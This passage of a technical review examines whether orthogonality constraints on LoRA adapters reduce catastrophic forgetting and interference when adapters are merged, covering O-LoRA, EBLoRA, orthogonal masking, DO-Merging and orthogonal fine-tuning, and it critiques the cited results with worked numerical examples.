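### How much forgetting the constraints prevent

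Wang and colleagues trained the language model T5-large on sequences of text tasks. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, across all tasks after training.

| Method | Five tasks | Fifteen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter for all tasks in turn | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| A new adapter for each task | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 80.0 | 76.5 |

The penalty is the only difference between O-LoRA and the second row, so it added the 8 to 9 points. It also helped preserve general knowledge. An instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B scored 37.5% on MMLU before learning the five tasks. Afterwards it scored 28.6% without the penalty and 33.6% with it.

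The penalty doesn't always help. In *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Steele (2026) trained a vision transformer on ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes, one after another. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 12.9 points with O-LoRA and 13.5 with ordinary LoRA, a difference well within the variation between runs (p = 0.73). The average angle between the tasks' gradient subspaces was about 60 degrees with both methods. Steele concludes that the tasks were already nearly orthogonal, so the penalty had little to add. But an angle of 60 degrees has a cosine of 0.5, while orthogonal subspaces would have a cosine of 0, so a simpler explanation is that the penalty did not separate the gradients.

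O-LoRA may also fail to make its adapters orthogonal. *Is Parameter Collision Hindering Continual Learning in LLMs?* (2024) found that a penalty favouring adapters with mostly zero weights made them more orthogonal than O-LoRA's penalty did, and also reduced forgetting. *DevFD* (2025), which trains adapters to detect new kinds of forged faces, found orthogonal subspaces insufficient and added a constraint on the gradients.

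Steele also proposes a general law linking forgetting to θ, the smallest angle between two tasks' gradient subspaces. On synthetic tasks, forgetting closely followed 1.93 sin²θ − 0.07 (r = 0.994). By this formula, forgetting increases as tasks become more orthogonal, the opposite of what O-LoRA assumes. Steele attributes this to more dissimilar tasks also being easier to forget.

This is weak evidence about whether orthogonality helps. Across pairs of CIFAR-100 tasks, larger angles went with less forgetting (correlation −0.507), but there were too few pairs to be confident. Within single layers, the correlation was positive in six of seven cases, meaning larger angles went with more forgetting. The derivation of the law also has a gap, because it bounds forgetting by a term with cos θ, which falls as the angle grows, and then replaces that term with one in sin²θ, which rises.

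One method in Steele's experiments did prevent forgetting completely. It kept a separate adapter for each task and activated only the one for the current task. Its final accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 86.0% for ordinary LoRA. An inactive adapter adds nothing to the output, so it can't interfere. However, the method requires knowing which task each input belongs to.

### Adapters with a few dominant directions

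How an adapter distributes its effect over directions may matter as much as its angle to other adapters. The singular value decomposition splits the adapter's update BA into r simpler changes, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength. In *Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation*, Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that a few of these changes account for most of an adapter's size, and that the imbalance grows during training.

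To test whether this causes interference, they trained one adapter per task and merged the adapters, either as trained or after replacing each adapter's strengths with their average. Equal strengths preserved much more of what the adapters had learned. But averaging also makes an adapter smaller, so some of the benefit could come from smaller changes. For example, averaging strengths of 8, 1 and 1 gives three strengths of 3.33, which reduces the sum of their squares from 66 to 33. Gu and colleagues also compared adapters under disturbances of matched size, and those trained with equal strengths were more robust.

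EBLoRA writes the adapter as sUVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are orthogonal unit vectors and the single number s gives every direction the same strength. The image question-answering model LLaVA was trained on six tasks in turn. The last column of the table shows the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

| Method | Final average accuracy | Change on earlier tasks |
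|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 61.4 | −15.4 |
| O-LoRA | 64.1 | −11.1 |
| Orthogonal U and V, separate strengths | 68.1 | −7.1 |
| Orthogonal U and V, equal strengths | 70.2 | −5.1 |
| The same, also orthogonal to old gradients | 72.1 | −2.6 |

The largest improvement over LoRA came from making the directions within each adapter orthogonal to each other, which does not involve earlier tasks. Giving these directions equal strength reduced the loss by another 2 points. Making the adapters orthogonal to the stored gradients of earlier tasks then roughly halved the remaining loss. Adjusting the starting value of s for each layer reduced the loss to 2.0 points.

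### A test with exactly orthogonal outputs

An engineer can also merge adapters from separate training runs by adding them all to one model. For instance, a user of an image generator might combine an adapter for a particular dog with one for a particular backpack. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested whether merging works better when the adapters' outputs are exactly orthogonal.

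With two adapters, the method randomly assigns each entry of the layer's output to one of them, doubles that adapter's contribution to the entry, and sets the other's to zero. For example, if the adapters produce (2, 4, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 5, 1), the dot product is 18. If the first adapter is assigned the first and last entries, the outputs become (4, 0, 0, 6) and (0, 4, 10, 0), and their dot product is 0.

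As a control, Zhang and colleagues used ordinary random dropout, which chooses the entries to drop independently for each adapter. On average, a quarter of the entries receive contributions from both adapters and a quarter receive neither. Both methods discard half of each adapter's output, so comparing them separates the effect of orthogonality from the effect of masking.

They trained an adapter for the image generator SDXL on each of the 30 concepts in the DreamBooth dataset, then merged the adapters in all 435 pairs. Each method generated four images per pair, 1,740 in total, and corresponding images from the three methods started from the same random noise. Five people saw reference pictures of the two concepts and chose the image that represented both better, and the majority vote decided each case. CLIP similarity measures how similar two images are in content, with a maximum of 1.

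| Comparison | CLIP similarity | Preferred method |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition and random dropout | 0.912 | Plain addition, 84.0% |
| Plain addition and orthogonal masks | 0.915 | Plain addition, 81.3% |
| Orthogonal masks and random dropout | 0.935 | Orthogonal masks, 52.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that orthogonality brings no tangible benefit. The masks beat random dropout by only 52.7% to 47.3%, which rules out a large benefit from this kind of orthogonality but not a small one. If all 1,740 comparisons were independent, the standard error would be 1.2 points, and 52.7% would be just distinguishable from an even split. But the comparisons reuse the same 30 adapters and five judges, so the true uncertainty is larger.

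The CLIP scores are weak evidence of whether merging worked, because they compare the methods' images with each other and not with the two concepts. Two images of the dog without the backpack would also be very similar.

Masking also made the images worse. On one quality measure, MUSIQ, plain addition scored 62.8, orthogonal masks 59.7 and random dropout 59.6. The lower quality probably explains why the judges preferred plain addition, and it could have hidden a benefit of orthogonality. The masking itself is a better explanation for the loss than the one Zhang and colleagues suggest, which is that overlap between adapters may improve images. Plain addition allows overlap and gave the best quality, but random dropout also allows overlap and had the lowest quality on all five measures they used.

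### Evidence from task accuracy

Studies that merge adapters for tasks with correct answers give more support to reducing overlap. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DO-Merging, which first makes small adjustments to the finished adapters, without using any data, to bring their weights closer to orthogonal. It then merges the length and direction of each column of the weight changes separately, so that adapters with large weights don't dominate. If two adapters have the columns (10, 0) and (0, 1), their sum is (10, 1), which points almost entirely in the first adapter's direction. Merging the directions separately gives the direction (1, 1).

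On eight image classification tasks, a small vision transformer averaged 74.1% accuracy with plain addition, 77.9% with DO-Merging and 88.1% with a separate adapter for each task. On eight language tasks, T5-base averaged 77.4% with plain addition, 80.9% with DO-Merging and 84.6% with separate adapters. About three-quarters of DO-Merging's gain over plain addition on the language tasks came from one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy rose from 55.2% to 75.8%.

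These gains come from both changes together. Zheng and colleagues also examined orthogonality separately and found that merged accuracy rose as the adapters became more orthogonal, while each adapter's accuracy on its own task stayed about the same.

Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025), in *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*, compared adapters that already differed in overlap. They trained separate adapters for GPT-2 Small on questions about mathematics, medicine and finance, added them in pairs, and compared each sum with a single adapter trained on both datasets. The cosine is the root mean square over 36 weight matrices, and lower perplexity is better.

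| Adapters added | Cosine | Perplexity, one adapter | Perplexity, sum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and medicine | 0.051 | 482.9 | 438.9 | −9.1% |
| Mathematics and finance | 0.058 | 93.8 | 98.1 | +4.5% |
| Finance and medicine | 0.071 | 205.6 | 262.3 | +27.6% |

The pairs with less overlap did better, but three pairs are too few to establish a trend. The one pair that improved also had by far the weakest baseline. Adding all three adapters raised perplexity by 49.7% relative to joint training. Cao and colleagues describe the adapters as nearly orthogonal, as one would expect of independent matrices. But two random adapters of this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.001, so these overlapped about 50 times more than expected by chance.

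Orthogonal weight changes can also interfere when merged. In an example from *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024), two models' weight changes are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are orthogonal and sum to (0, 2). For the input (1, 0), the first change alone adds 1 to the output and the second alone subtracts 1, but the merged change leaves the output unchanged.

Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, therefore aim to make each adapter orthogonal to the other tasks' inputs, as InfLoRA does. They found that these inputs usually span the whole space, so every nonzero A₂ responds to some of them. They initialize the rows of A₂ to the directions along which the other tasks' inputs vary least. If the variances along three orthogonal directions are 4, 1 and 0.01, a rank-1 adapter would start with the third. Its average squared response to those inputs would be 0.01, compared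 with 1.67 for a random direction.

Keeping A₂ fixed reduced accuracy on the new task, so Zhang and Zhou let it change during training, by up to about 14%. When adapters for eight language tasks were merged by plain addition, their method raised average performance from 70.0% to 76.6% in RoBERTa-large and from 63.3% to 72.8% in Llama 3 8B. With another merging method, TIES, average performance in Llama 3 fell slightly, from 53.0% to 52.7%. More data about the other tasks did not always help. With a third merging method, RoBERTa reached 81.2% without their method, 83.3% with it using 100 examples per task, and 78.6% using 5,000. They suggest that strict separation may discard knowledge that the tasks share.

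### Why images and task accuracy may give different answers

In the accuracy experiments, each test input belongs to one task, and any response from another task's adapter is unwanted, so ideally A₂h = 0. In image composition, both adapters must respond to the same prompt, because the picture should contain both the dog and the backpack. An adapter that produced no output on the other's inputs could fail to add its own concept. Success then depends on how later layers combine the two adapters' outputs, which orthogonality within one layer does not determine.

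The methods also differ in how much they sacrifice for orthogonality. DO-Merging adjusts the weights slightly, and Zhang and Zhou choose directions that matter little to other tasks. Random masks remove half of each adapter's output, whether or not that half caused interference. Finally, the evaluation measures differ. Accuracy rises when interference turns fewer correct answers into wrong ones, whereas people choosing between two images may respond mainly to sharpness and detail.

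### Rotating the weights

Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) does not separate tasks at all. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*, introduced it to adapt image generators. Each column of the original weight matrix W₀ contains the incoming weights of one neuron, so the layer computes W₀ᵀx. OFT replaces W₀ with RW₀, where R is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that RᵀR = I. For two neurons w and v,

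(Rw)·(Rv) = wᵀRᵀRv = w·v.

All neurons therefore keep their lengths and the angles between them. Qiu and colleagues hypothesise that these angles hold much of the model's knowledge.

To keep R orthogonal during training, OFT computes it as (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹, where Qᵀ = −Q. If Q has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), then R has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation by 53 degrees. R turns the neurons (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are still at right angles. But the layer's output for the input (1, 0) changes from (1, 0) to (0.6, −0.8).

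Since (RW₀)ᵀx = W₀ᵀ(Rᵀx), the edited layer gives the same output for x as the original layer would for the rotated input Rᵀx. The output for x therefore stays the same only if R leaves x unchanged or W₀ᵀ maps the difference Rᵀx − x to zero. OFT does not require R to leave any particular inputs unchanged, so it doesn't protect any chosen behaviour unless an engineer adds that condition.

A full rotation of 4,096 dimensions has 8.4 million free parameters. OFT usually divides the dimensions into blocks and rotates each block separately. With blocks of 32, this takes 63,488 parameters, about as many as LoRA with rank 8.

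The constraint seems to stabilise training. When Qiu and colleagues removed it in one experiment, the model no longer produced realistic images. Their later paper, *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes OFT as preventing catastrophic forgetting. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) confirms that exact OFT preserves the angles through any number of successive edits, but notes that this does not show that the angles are what preserves knowledge. It cites a 2024 study in which a similar method without the orthogonality constraint was about as stable.

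Computing an exact rotation at every step is slow, so *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the approximation I + S, where Sᵀ = −S, and restores exact orthogonality only when S grows too large. The deviation from orthogonality equals the square of S's size, so an S of size 0.1 gives a deviation of 0.01.

Merging two rotations by averaging them usually does not produce a rotation. For example, averaging a rotation by 0 degrees with one by 90 degrees gives a matrix that shrinks every vector in the plane by 29%. *Orthogonal Model Merging* (2026) avoids this by merging the matrices Q instead and converting the result back into a rotation. This preserves the angles between neurons but not necessarily what either model learned. If one task needs a rotation by 60 degrees and another needs the opposite rotation in the same plane, the two matrices Q cancel and the merged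 layer is the same as the original.
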